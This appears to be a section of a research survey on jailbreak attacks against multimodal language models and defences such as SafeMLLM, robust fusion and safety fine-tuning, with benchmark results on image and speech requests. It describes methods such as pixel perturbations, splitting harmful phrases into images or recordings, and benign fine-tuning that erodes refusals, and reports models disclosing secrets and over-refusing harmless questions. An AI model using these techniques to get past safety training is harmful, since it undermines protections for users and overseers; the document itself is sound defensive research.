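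### Hardening the language model against image jailbreaks

Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, also trained the connector and the language model while freezing the encoder. Their method, SafeMLLM, uses two blocks of adjustable vectors instead of attacked images. One block goes before a harmful request, where visual tokens would normally go, and the other goes after it. Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the vectors to make the model more likely to comply than to refuse, and the second teaches the model to refuse despite them.

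This avoids computing gradients through the encoder. The adjustable vectors can also take values that no real image would produce, so in this respect the model trains against a wider range of attacks than an attacker could create by changing pixels.

Yin and colleagues tested two sizes each of MiniGPT-v4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. The ImgJP and VAA attacks optimise an image's pixels, and GCG optimises a string of text added to the request. In all three attacks, the attacker had the model's weights, including any changes the defence made to them.

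| Attack | Original models, average success | After SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | 64.00% | 1.50% |
| VAA | 35.83% | 0.42% |
| GCG | 59.00% | 0.00% |
| FigStep | 35.00% | 0.00% |

These gains are little evidence for hardening the connector, even though it was among the trained parts. The adjustable vectors enter the model after the connector, so the loss used to train refusals doesn't depend on the connector's weights and can't update them. Those weights change only through a separate loss that preserves good answers to ordinary questions about images. The resistance to jailbreaks must therefore come mainly from the language model.

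The ordinary questions are essential. When Yin and colleagues left them out, the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP refused so many harmless requests that its score for helpful answers fell from 7.34 to 1.97 out of 10. Judged only by its low jailbreak rate, the model would have seemed successful.

The block of vectors in the image position also matters. Without it, ImgJP succeeded 23% of the time on the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, 5% on MiniGPT-v4 and 1% on LLaVA. With the full method, the attack succeeded 0% of the time on all three. InstructBLIP's language model therefore benefited most from training on adversarial inputs in place of visual tokens.

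Ordinary safety fine-tuning gives much less protection against optimised pixels. VLGuard, which trains a model to refuse harmful combinations of images and questions, cut FigStep's success on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA from 40% to 2%, but the success of ImgJP, a pixel attack, rose from 75% to 88% on the same model. So a model can do very well on FigStep without being robust to pixel attacks.

Adversarial training of the language model can work against jailbreaks even though it failed to restore accurate captions, because the model can refuse a request without interpreting the image correctly. In ImgJP, the harmful request arrives as text, so the model can recognise and refuse it even if the visual tokens are badly corrupted. When captioning, the model can get the answer only from those tokens.

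For comparison, Yin and colleagues used CAT, a method that trains a language model against perturbed word embeddings. They applied it to the language model alone, then attached the existing encoder and connector, neither of which had any adversarial training. ImgJP's average success fell from 67% to 6.5% on the two LLaVA models, and from 64% to about 20% across all six models.

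## Other ways of joining image and text

If the connector were the main weakness, models that join image and text in another way should be harder to attack. Some models give the language model access to the image through extra attention layers, some turn the image into discrete tokens like those for words, and some feed pixels almost directly into the language model. A perturbed image can still do serious damage in the first two designs, and early evidence suggests it can steer the third.

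### Cross-attention layers

Flamingo's developers inserted cross-attention layers into a frozen language model, and at each of these layers the text tokens collect information from the image. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision also uses cross-attention. One attention head computes

output = softmax(Q(T) · K(I)ᵀ / √d) · V(I)

T holds the text vectors and I the image vectors. Q, K and V are trained matrices, and d is the number of entries in a query vector. The softmax produces a set of weights over the image vectors for each word, and the word's output is the sum of the vectors in V(I), weighted accordingly.

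As in a Q-Former, a perturbation can change both what a word receives, through V(I), and which parts of the image it attends to, through K(I), at every cross-attention layer. Flamingo also keeps a resampler before these layers, so its design redirects the connector's output but doesn't remove the connector.

OpenFlamingo-9B and LLaVA-1.5-7B are the closest to a matched pair. They share an image encoder but have different language models, as Liu and colleagues note in their AdPO paper. Schlarmann and colleagues' end-to-end attack at 4/255 left both with caption scores close to zero. OpenFlamingo's cross-attention evidently gives no protection against a strong attack through this encoder, though a moderate difference between the designs might not show up in scores this low.

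Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, viewed cross-attention more favourably. They ran PGD attacks on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision using 500 VQA v2 questions. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.0% and Llama's from 42.8% to 33.0%. At 128/255, LLaVA scored 67.4% and Llama 37.4%. They consider Llama more robust because its accuracy fell less at large budgets, and suggest that its cross-attention adapter may be one reason.

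These results are weak evidence. Meta reports 75.2% for Llama on this benchmark, so something in the setup probably went wrong, as Fox and colleagues acknowledge. Llama also did better at 128/255 than at 8/255. The larger budget permits every image that the smaller one does, so a thorough search would do at least as much damage with it. A model that already guesses many answers from the question alone also has little accuracy left to lose.

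Tian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, modified the cross-attention in ALBEF, TCL and BLIP, older models that match images with texts. They reason that function words such as "the" carry so little meaning that an attacker can easily pull an image towards them. Their defence, FDA, computes the attention between function words and the image separately, then subtracts it from the full attention.

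On BLIP, a targeted attack at 4/255 made text-to-image retrieval fail 86.4% of the time without FDA and 28.4% with it. But when the attacker masked the function words while computing the perturbation, FDA lowered the success rate only from 71.3% to 60.6%. On TCL, this adapted attack worked slightly more often with the defence than without it. Tian and colleagues also found that adding FDA to adversarial training gave little extra protection against untargeted attacks. Changing how text uses the image can therefore weaken some attacks, but much of the benefit disappears when the attacker adapts to the defence.

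### Image tokens in a shared vocabulary

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes Chameleon, a 2024 model from Meta, as handling text and images in a shared discrete token space. An image tokenizer encodes the picture as a list of vectors and replaces each one with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. These entries join the text tokens in one sequence, and a single transformer processes both from its first layer, an approach called early fusion.

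Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, studied what a perturbation does to such tokens. If hᵢ is the encoder's vector at position i and eₖ is the codebook entry with number k, the tokenizer outputs

qᵢ = argminₖ ‖hᵢ − eₖ‖

This rounding can erase a disturbance or enlarge it. Suppose the codebook has entries at 0 and 1, and the clean vector is the single number 0.4, which rounds to 0. A disturbance of 0.05 moves it to 0.45, which still rounds to 0, but a disturbance of 0.15 moves it to 0.55, which rounds to 1 and so changes the output by 1.

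Rounding also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but attackers work around this by computing gradients as if the rounding step passed its input through unchanged. Text is awkward to attack because it is discrete, but discrete image tokens give little protection because the pixels behind them are still continuous.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked UniTok-MLLM, which combines a discrete image tokenizer with LLaMA-2-7B, but did not test Chameleon. UniTok-MLLM's average accuracy on three question-answering datasets fell from 66.9% to 10.0% under a 2/255 attack and to 6.4% under a 4/255 attack. They then trained only the tokenizer's encoder, using a loss like FARE's, and left the codebook and language model unchanged. When they trained with perturbations of up to 12/255, accuracy under the 4/255 attack rose to 40.0%, while clean accuracy fell to 57.5%. This repair also worked in LLaVA,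 where an MLP follows the encoder, and most of it evidently carries over to UniTok-MLLM.

The number of image tokens an attack changes is a poor measure of how much damage it does. In FuseLIP, an early-fusion model for matching images and texts, even failed attacks changed about 125 of the 128 image tokens. This may be because many codebook entries are close enough in meaning to replace one another.

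Fewer new models may need this kind of defence. According to *From Tokens to Trajectories* (2026), developers of models that both read and generate images are moving from shared discrete vocabularies to continuous representations.

### Models without a separate encoder

Google's Gemma-4 12B and Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small have no separate vision encoder. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes how each model takes in pixels. Gemma cuts the image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and multiplies the 6,912 colour values in each patch by one matrix, which gives a vector of 3,840 numbers. Inkling-Small passes patches of 40 by 40 pixels through a four-layer MLP.

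A perturbation therefore reaches the language model's input without first passing through a large vision network. Like Qwen2.5-VL's merger, Gemma's matrix outputs fewer numbers than it receives, so some pixel changes have no effect. But an attacker can still use up to 3,840 independent directions in each patch.

However, the early layers of the language model apparently act as an encoder, with no separate connector after them. Harwath and colleagues gave Gemma the same photographs with no caption, the right caption or a wrong one. The vectors for the image tokens hardly changed with the caption until about layer 12 of 48. They then processed text, image and audio separately up to a chosen layer and combined them there. On questions that require both the image and the audio, accuracy stayed near its usual 40.4% when they combined the inputs by layer 12, but fell to the 25% expected from guessing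 when they combined them at much later layers.

Harwath and colleagues did not test robustness. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack in which an image perturbed within a budget of 8/255 steers a later answer also works on Gemma-4 12B. So a model can be vulnerable without a separate encoder or connector. The experiments don't show whether such a model is more or less vulnerable than a conventional one.

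Encoder-free designs should at least make it harder to attack a closed model through a public component. Many attacks on LLaVA need only its public CLIP encoder, and a closed encoder-free model would have no such encoder. This doesn't help Gemma, because its weights are public.

### Letting clean inputs overrule a corrupted one

If one input to a model with several inputs is corrupted, the model could in principle rely on the others. Research on this idea, called robust fusion, mostly concerns systems with several sensors. In *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning*, Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues (2021) described the fusion mechanism as a key vulnerability of multimodal models.

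Earlier defences dealt with ordinary corruption of a single source, such as noise or occlusion. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) extended that work to deliberate attacks. They found that an attack on one input could defeat a model even when its two other inputs were clean. For example, suppose a model averages the scores from three sources. If two clean sources each put "cut" ahead of "wash" by 3 points, and the attacked source puts "wash" ahead by 10, the average puts "wash" ahead by 4/3.

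Their remedy adds a small network, the odd-one-out detector, which compares the features from all the sources. For three sources it outputs four probabilities: one for each source being corrupted and one for all of them being clean. The model also has four ways of combining features, and weights them by these probabilities:

output = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃ + o₀e₀

Here e₀ uses every source, while e₁, e₂ and e₃ leave out sources 1, 2 and 3 respectively. If the detector assigns a probability of 0.9 to source 1 being corrupted, e₁ gets 90% of the weight.

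Yang and colleagues trained the detector and the fusion layers on attacked inputs but kept the feature extractors frozen. The table shows scores under attacks on one source at a time, by an attacker who knows the defence fully. The scores are accuracy for the action and sentiment tasks and average precision for the car task.

| Task and attacked source | Ordinary fusion, clean → attacked | Robust fusion, clean → attacked | Model without that source | Corruption detected |
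|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in video (verbs), frames | 59.0 → 0.1 | 61.5 → 48.0 | 55.8 | 73.4% |
| Finding cars, camera | 93.5 → 14.3 | 90.6 → 85.1 | 90.4 | 93.5% |
| Sentiment (two classes), text | 79.8 → 39.5 | 82.0 → 66.1 | 69.8 | 86.4% |

When one source is corrupted, robust fusion recovers most of what the others can provide. The car system's camera and two depth maps contain much of the same information, so a corrupted one is easy to spot. Video frames, motion and sound have less information in common, and the detector does worse on them.

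These results seem to conflict with those for LLaVA, where adversarially training the parts after an ordinary CLIP encoder gave no protection. But Yang and colleagues' later layers can discard the fragile features rather than having to repair them, because two clean sources remain.

*Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) starts from the finding that some inputs are much easier to attack than others, and trains the model to reduce its sensitivity to all of them in a balanced way. Balance matters because, according to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), hardening one input can make a model more vulnerable through another. The survey also describes MMCert, which gives provable limits on the damage an attack can do.

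In *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) apply a consistency check called FlowGuard to multimodal language models. It compares a model's predictions from the text alone, from the image alone and from both together. These predictions are compatible for ordinary inputs but tend to disagree for harmful ones. The check can flag an input as suspicious, but it doesn't recover the right answer.

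### When only the image holds the answer

Suppose a user asks what colour a car is, and a perturbation makes a blue car look red to the model. The question fits either colour, so a detector can't catch the change by comparing the image with the text. Even with a perfect detector, the model could only ignore the image and guess the colour, and in a captioning task it would have nothing to describe.

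A second source that overlaps with the image, such as a written description, would help only partly, because a disagreement between the two shows that something is wrong but not which source to trust. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this problem in cars and proposes also checking each sensor against its own recent readings, but a single photograph has no earlier readings to compare.

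Another approach derives extra signals from the image. *SIFT-Graph* (2025) lists defences that add edges, segmentation masks or frequency components. These may be harder to disturb than the encoder's features, but they come from the same pixels, unlike a car's radar, which an attack on the camera doesn't alter. An attacker who knows about the extra signals can search for a change to the image that disturbs them too.

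Using two encoders doesn't solve the problem either. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models with Architecture and Prompt Design* (Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that combines DINOv2 with CLIP, giving DINOv2 an attacked image and CLIP the clean one. The COCO caption score still fell from 113.8 to 6.0, so the corrupted features overwhelmed the clean ones, as in ordinary sensor fusion. With SigLIP in place of CLIP, the score fell from 125.9 to 25.2.

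In a model with several encoders, the connector would be a natural place to detect when one encoder's features don't match the others', since it receives features from all of them. This would require at least three encoders to form a majority, and an attacker could still try to fool several with one image.

### Which design choices have been compared?

The same 2024 study is an early attempt to find out which parts of the design matter for robustness. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used the Prismatic models, which let them change one part at a time, and attacked the models end to end with APGD at 8/255. The table gives COCO caption scores.

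| Encoder and image width | Language model | Clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 224 pixels | Vicuna 7B | 116.4 → 6.3 |
| SigLIP, 224 pixels | Vicuna 7B | 118.7 → 7.3 |
| DINOv2, 224 pixels | Vicuna 7B | 104.8 → 2.1 |
| CLIP, 336 pixels | Vicuna 7B | 119.0 → 12.5 |
| SigLIP, 384 pixels | Vicuna 7B | 124.1 → 6.9 |
| CLIP, 336 pixels | Mistral 7B | 109.2 → 28.4 |

The choice of encoder made little difference, and higher resolution helped CLIP but not SigLIP. A larger language model didn't help, as Vicuna 7B did better than the 13B version on half of the datasets. Replacing Vicuna with Mistral raised the score under attack more than any change of encoder or resolution, although each language model has its own trained connector, which may contribute to the gain.

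None of these encoders had been trained on attacked images. The adversarially trained encoders in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* have since produced much larger gains, so the small differences between encoders in 2024 are weak evidence of what a better encoder can do.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not vary the method of joining image and text. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) argues that the method affects how much control an attacker gains, and that targeted attacks are easier on BLIP-2 than on LLaVA or OpenFlamingo. But those models differ in much more than their joining method. No published robustness comparison of joining methods seems to hold the encoder, training data and language model fixed.

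A controlled comparison of connectors would train three versions of a model on the same data, using the same encoder and language model but joining them with an MLP, cross-attention or discrete tokens. It would then run equally strong end-to-end attacks on each version. It should also report each version's score without the image, because a model that ignores images can appear robust.

Encoder-free models need a different control because they can't use the same pretrained encoder. The fairest one would be a model with an encoder trained from scratch along with the language model. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) found that such an encoder performs about as well as a pretrained one when both get the same total computation, so this control need not be less accurate.

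## Whether refusals learned on text hold for images and speech

A model can read a picture correctly and still be unsafe if it carries out a request in the picture that it would refuse as text. Safety training uses mostly written requests, so it may not cover the same requests given as images or recordings. The user only has to change the form of the request and doesn't need to make small changes to the pixels.

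### A fair test

A tester needs to present the same harmful request as text, as text beside a harmless image, as an image and as speech, and have the same judge score all the answers. If harmful answers are more common with the harmless image than with text alone, the presence of an image is enough to weaken refusals. If they are more common only when the image contains the request, the model must be handling requests in that form differently.

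The tester also has to check that the model understood each version, because a model that can't read a picture can't carry out the request in it. Suppose a model is given 100 requests. It understands all of them as text and gives harmful answers to 10. It can read only 20 of them as images and gives harmful answers to 8 of those. Over all 100 requests, the model looks slightly safer with images, with a harmful answer rate of 8% compared with 10% for text. Over the requests it understood, the rate is 40% for images and 10% for text.

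Even that comparison can mislead, because the 20 readable requests might be ones that the model tends to answer harmfully in any form. If 6 of the 10 harmful answers to text came from those requests, the 40% should be compared with 30%, the rate for text on the same 20 requests. The tester should therefore compare two versions only on the requests that the model interpreted correctly in both.

Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) came close to this design in *Omni-SafetyBench*. They turned each of 972 harmful requests into 24 versions, using text, images, video and synthetic speech. To check understanding, they asked the model a separate, harmless question about what it perceived. Five language models then voted on whether the model had understood the input, whether its answer to the real request was harmful and whether it had refused. The votes matched human judgments 92% of the time on a sample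 of 500 responses.

Their rates include only requests the model understood, but that set can differ between versions. A model that declines to describe a disturbing picture would probably also count as not having understood it, which would remove some of its refusals from the score.

### Requests in images

MiniCPM-o 2.6, an open model that accepts text, images and speech, gave harmful answers to 15.62% of the requests when they were given as text. The rate was 62.32% when the harmful phrase appeared as written words in an image, and 49.75% when a synthetic voice spoke it.

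However, these versions change both the medium of the harmful phrase and the structure of the request. Only the harmful phrase moves into the image or recording, while the rest of the instruction stays in text and refers to it. The model therefore has to combine two inputs to detect the harmful request, which the text version states outright.

Pan and colleagues also tested versions in which text, an image, a video or a recording arrives alone. MiniCPM-o's average rate over these four is 17.63%. Since text alone has a rate of 15.62%, the other three must average

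(4 × 17.63 − 15.62) / 3 ≈ 18.3%

which is barely higher than text. So changing the form of the request costs this model little on average, although the average could hide a bad result for one of the three. Most of the harm seems to come from dividing the request between two inputs, or from having an image or recording next to the text at all. A text version with the harmful phrase in a separate paragraph would help to distinguish these explanations.

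The table gives rates of harmful answers for six of the eleven models that Pan and colleagues tested, averaged over the versions of each kind.

| Model | One type of input alone | Image, video or speech, with text | Image or video, speech and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.63% | 47.28% | 60.17% |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.06% | 36.84% | 36.57% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.23% | 21.45% | 24.18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.83% | 19.76% | 27.54% |
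| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.25% | 9.34% | 11.28% |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60.34% | 57.82% | 64.91% |

Combining inputs makes most of these models less safe, though by very different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changes, so a model can accept several kinds of input without becoming much less safe when they are combined. Unified-IO 2 also hardly changes, but only because it refuses so little to begin with.

Omni-SafetyBench doesn't include a version that pairs a complete written request with an irrelevant picture. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested that case on older models, using 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless image that the model didn't need in order to answer. They also replaced the image with a written caption or a blank picture.

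| Model | Text alone | Text and caption | Text and image | Text and blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.91% | 5.52% | 61.53% | 56.87% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.68% | 1.25% | 31.80% | 38.51% |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.13% | 5.32% | 57.09% | 52.36% |

The request is always in plain text, so misreading the picture can't affect the result. The blank image has nearly the same effect as the real one, so the picture's content can't be the main cause. In these models, the mere presence of visual tokens suppresses refusals that work well without them. The effect was smaller on a second dataset of jailbreak prompts, where the rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 12.73% without an image to 21.52% with one.

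More recent open models show a smaller gap. *CSR-Bench* (2026) compares questions that pair an image with text against text-only versions with the same meaning. Seven of the eight models scored 7.0 to 13.8 points lower on safety with images, while MiniCPM-4.5 scored 4.7 points higher. The image questions also require the model to combine the image with the text, so the gap may again reflect the difficulty of doing that.

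*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) makes a more even comparison by disguising harmful requests the same way in text and images. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 40.9% of the requests when they were presented as images and 10.7% when they were presented as text.

These rates are for the best of five attempts, so the rate for a single attempt could be as low as a fifth of each figure. Three language models judged the answers and marked misunderstandings separately from refusals, but neither counts as a success. A low success rate can therefore mean that a model misunderstood the request rather than refused it.

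### Refusals that never carried over, and refusals worn away

A model may answer a harmful request with an image because its refusals never extended to images, or because visual fine-tuning (the second stage of LLaVA's training) wore them away. Separating the two takes three refusal rates: B for the original language model on text, T for the vision-language model on text, and I for the vision-language model on images. The total loss splits into two parts:

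B − I = (B − T) + (T − I)

A large B − T means fine-tuning has damaged refusals even for text. A large T − I means the model still refuses requests in text but not in images.

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured all three in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*. They collected 20,531 images of subjects such as weapons, gore and cigarettes, generated a caption for each, and asked models to describe either the image or the caption's content. The table shows how often the models refused or otherwise avoided a toxic response when the subject was a gun.

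| Model | Original language model, text (B) | Vision-language model, text (T) | Vision-language model, image (I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 52.46% | 51.94% | 1.95% |
| InstructBLIP | 39.45% | 39.27% | 0.75% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.42% | 86.90% | 5.72% |

Nearly all of the loss occurs between T and I, and the other six subjects show the same pattern. Misreading can't explain the loss, because a wrong description would usually be harmless and so count as a successful defence.

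The task is questionable, however, because describing a photograph of a gun or a cigarette does little harm. A model that rarely refuses may be behaving sensibly. The results are evidence that models treat a picture and its caption differently, but weaker evidence that models are dangerous when given pictures.

The gap T − I could also include damage from fine-tuning, if that training weakened refusals only when an image is present. InstructBLIP can be used to check this because its developers trained the connector and kept the language model frozen, so the weights that produced refusals on text were unchanged when the model described the images. In InstructBLIP, at least, the refusals never carried over to images.

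Other models do lose refusals on text. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 Chat 7B on LLaVA's data, updating the language model's weights, after using automatic filters to remove unsafe text and images. Even so, the success rate of harmful written requests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Harmful requests with images succeeded 96.2% of the time.

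Fine-tuning also removed some mistaken refusals. The original model refused 68.0% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the fine-tuned model refused 19.6%. The training seems to have made the model more willing to answer in general.

These results seem to conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, who found almost no loss on text. The kind of request may explain much of the difference. In the Llama 2 experiment, the success rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench, which is mostly direct requests, but from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts.

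Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* when they compared three vision-language models with the language models they were built from. LLaVA-1.5-13B gave harmful answers more often than Vicuna, by 6 percentage points for direct questions and 27.5 for questions with a jailbreak prompt. Visual fine-tuning may leave a model nearly as likely as before to refuse obvious harmful requests, but less likely to refuse disguised ones.

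The comparison with Vicuna is flawed, though, because LLaVA always received an image, either a relevant photograph or a blank one meant to imitate text-only use. The results for LLaVA with blank images show that a blank image isn't a neutral substitute for no image, so some of the difference from Vicuna may come from the image rather than from changes to the language model.

None of these studies trained the same model with its language model both frozen and unfrozen. A direct test would do this, starting both versions from the same language model and training them on the same data. Any extra harmful answers from the unfrozen version, on text or images, would come from changes to the language model.

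### More safety training on text

If refusals learned on text didn't carry over at all, further safety training on text wouldn't reduce harmful answers to images or speech. Pan and colleagues trained MiniCPM-o on two text-only datasets of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows how often the model answered harmfully when the harmful phrase was in the image or the recording, as before.

| Training | Text | Image with text | Speech with text |
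|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.62% | 62.32% | 49.75% |
| HH-Harmless | 5.72% | 40.48% | 26.82% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.79% | 50.44% | 36.49% |

Training on HH-Harmless cut harmful answers by 63% for text, 46% for speech and 35% for images. PKU-SafeRLHF had a weaker effect, but it also helped most for text and least for images. Refusals learned on text therefore partly carry over, more to speech than to images. With HH-Harmless, accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 44.83% to 43.96%, so the model didn't simply stop answering. But a harmful-answer rate of 40% is still high, and far above the rate for text before any extra training.

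Lee, Kim and colleagues found even less transfer in a model built on Tulu 2. Text-only preference training cut the success rate of harmful written requests from 64.7% to 40.9%, but the rate for requests with images fell only from 95.4% to 90.8%.

Refusals learned on images can also transfer poorly to text. When Lee, Kim and colleagues mixed refusals of harmful image requests into Llama 2's visual fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell from 96.2% to 3.1% on images but only from 54.4% to 44.8% on text. Written requests don't pass through the connector, so the connector can't have stopped the refusals from carrying over.

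Recognising harm seems to transfer between types of input better than refusing it. *OmniGuard* (2025) reports that a separate model trained to check inputs for harmful content still recognised much of the harm in a type of input left out of its training. Leaving out text also made the model worse at judging spoken requests, which suggests that some of what it learns from text applies to speech. Internal refusal directions found in multimodal models using text also have some effect when the input is an image or video, though *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports large differences between models.

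### How speech reaches the language model

The simplest spoken assistant transcribes a recording and gives the text to an ordinary language model. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cascaded system. Refusals learned on text should apply to it directly, except where the transcript contains errors. The language model gets no information about tone of voice or background noise, because the transcript leaves them out.

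Other systems have the same three parts as LLaVA, with an audio encoder in place of the vision encoder. The encoder is often a version of Whisper, a network that OpenAI trained to transcribe speech. Whisper produces about 50 vectors per second, so ten seconds of speech, perhaps 25 words, becomes 500 vectors. Many audio connectors therefore shorten the sequence as well as changing the size of each vector.

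Audio models use connectors similar to those for images. Audio Flamingo 3 has a two-layer MLP, and DeSTA2.5 has a Q-Former. Kimi-Audio also converts speech into discrete tokens, much as Chameleon does with images. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) describes Qwen2.5-Omni as passing Whisper's output to the language model with little change.

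An important difference between speech and images is how their encoders are trained. CLIP learned to match whole pictures with captions, while Whisper learned to produce the exact words spoken. One would therefore expect an audio encoder's output to be closer to text than an image encoder's, and refusals learned on text to carry over more easily to speech.

### Spoken and written requests

Refusals learned on text hold for plain requests to recent models. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model variants in English and Chinese, using the same requests as text, as clean synthetic speech and as speech with varied voices and backgrounds. It excluded any clip in which a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong. Without jailbreak prompts, every open model and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of harmful requests, and speech made little difference. Gemini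 3 Pro refused more often in speech, at 92.1% for clean speech compared with 82.5% for English text.

A model that misrecognized these requests would tend to give an irrelevant answer rather than refuse, so speech recognition errors are unlikely to explain the high refusal rates. Jailbreak prompts lowered refusal rates far more than switching from text to speech did. Over several turns of conversation, they cut refusal rates for written requests to below 15% for most models, and had a somewhat smaller effect on spoken requests.

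Older and smaller models do worse with speech. Aloufi and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal with 1,400 spoken requests in 14 categories, and counted only those that the models understood. By their measure, safety fell by about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4-Multimodal from text to speech. These are relative losses; the rates of harmful answers to speech were 11.4% and 9.9%. The models refused only about half of the spoken requests and gave harmless replies to most of the rest.

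Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, report refusal rates for spoken requests ranging from 100% for Qwen2.5-Omni to 60% for Voxtral-Mini. They excluded LLaMA-Omni because it refused almost nothing. DeSTA2.5, which uses a Q-Former and kept its language model frozen in training, refused 87%. Its language model also receives a transcript of the speech and may be refusing based on that, so the result doesn't establish that refusals can survive a Q-Former.

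MiniCPM-o's rate of nearly 50% harmful answers to speech is consistent with this pattern if dividing the request caused it. VoxSafeBench puts the whole harmful request in the recording, while the Omni-SafetyBench version puts only the harmful phrase there. Speech also isn't always safer than images. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst when a noisy recording accompanied the text, giving harmful answers to 16.83% and 50.83% of requests, respectively.

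Other safeguards carry over to speech less well than refusals of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues asked models to repeat, format or save secrets such as account numbers and passwords. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed the secret in 23.9% of cases when the request was written and 77.7% when it was spoken. Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified 98.0% of the secrets in clean English speech as sensitive but still disclosed 88.8% of them, so speech recognition errors can't explain the disclosures. The open models disclosed most of the secrets in both forms, though slightly fewer in speech. A model can therefore still refuse harmful requests when they are spoken but disclose secrets it would protect in text.

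A recording can also contain a reason for caution that the words lack, such as a child's voice asking how to use a power drill. In such cases, Gemini 3 Pro took the speaker's age into account 39.5% of the time, and GPT-4o-Audio never did. When Wang and colleagues added a written note that the speaker was a child, the best text model took it into account 92.5% of the time. The leading models could usually identify the cue in the recording when asked directly, so, as with the secrets, they had the information but often didn't act on it.

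The pattern for speech therefore partly matches the one for images. In both cases, recent models often refuse a complete request in a single input, but many fail to refuse when they have to combine inputs. None of these speech studies adds silence or irrelevant sound to a written request, which would be the equivalent of adding a blank image. Such a test would show whether any extra input weakens refusals or only visual tokens do.

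### Wearing away refusals with harmless speech

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals of harmful spoken requests, as it does for images. Roh and colleagues trained three audio models on harmless spoken questions and kept the audio encoders frozen. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to between 0.19% and 7.69% of spoken requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. Kimi-Audio's rate rose from 4.62% to 87.12% after it was trained on the quarter of the questions whose wording was closest to harmful requests. Training on a random quarter raised the rate only to 5.38%.

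The 87% rate is the highest of many runs. Training on the closest half gave 27.50%, and training on the closest three-quarters gave 16.92%. On a second set of harmful requests, the same model's rate rose only from 14.16% to 26.30%. The general finding is more certain than the size of the effect, since random samples of harmless speech also raised the rate in most conditions.

The encoders were frozen, so changes to them did not cause the damage. To see whether speech itself mattered, Roh and colleagues also trained two of the models on transcripts of the same questions, then tested both versions of each model on spoken AdvBench requests.

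| Model | Before training | After training on speech | After training on transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 20.19% | 2.12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 9.42% | 16.35% |

Harmless speech made Audio Flamingo 3 less safe, while the same questions in writing made it safer. Both made Qwen2.5-Omni less safe, and writing had the larger effect. Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to the connectors. They suggest that Audio Flamingo 3's MLP moves speech far from the region where the model learned to refuse text, while Qwen2.5-Omni keeps speech and text closer together.

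Both models use Qwen2.5-7B as their language model and a Whisper encoder, so they are better matched than most pairs. But their developers trained them differently, and they started with very different rates of harmful answers, so the connector is only one possible explanation. Foo and Lee also found that Qwen2.5-Omni's tendency to refuse spoken requests depends strongly on the language model's middle and late layers and hardly at all on the directions they removed at the connector, so the result doesn't mean that the connector produces the refusals.

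## Where the refusal is lost and what restores it

A vision-language model may answer a harmful request involving an image when it would refuse the same request in text. Researchers give two main explanations. One is the modality gap, meaning that visual tokens lie far from the vectors for text. Because safety training mostly used text, the model's refusals may not extend to visual tokens. The other is that the model processes the image's content correctly, but that content doesn't activate the layers that produce refusals.

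If the gap between image and text vectors is the cause, moving the image vectors closer to text should restore refusals without new safety training, and the connector is the natural place to do it. If unresponsive refusal layers are the cause, retraining the connector should help little, while changing the language model should help a lot. The explanations can overlap, since a gap that lasts into the middle layers might keep the refusal layers from responding.

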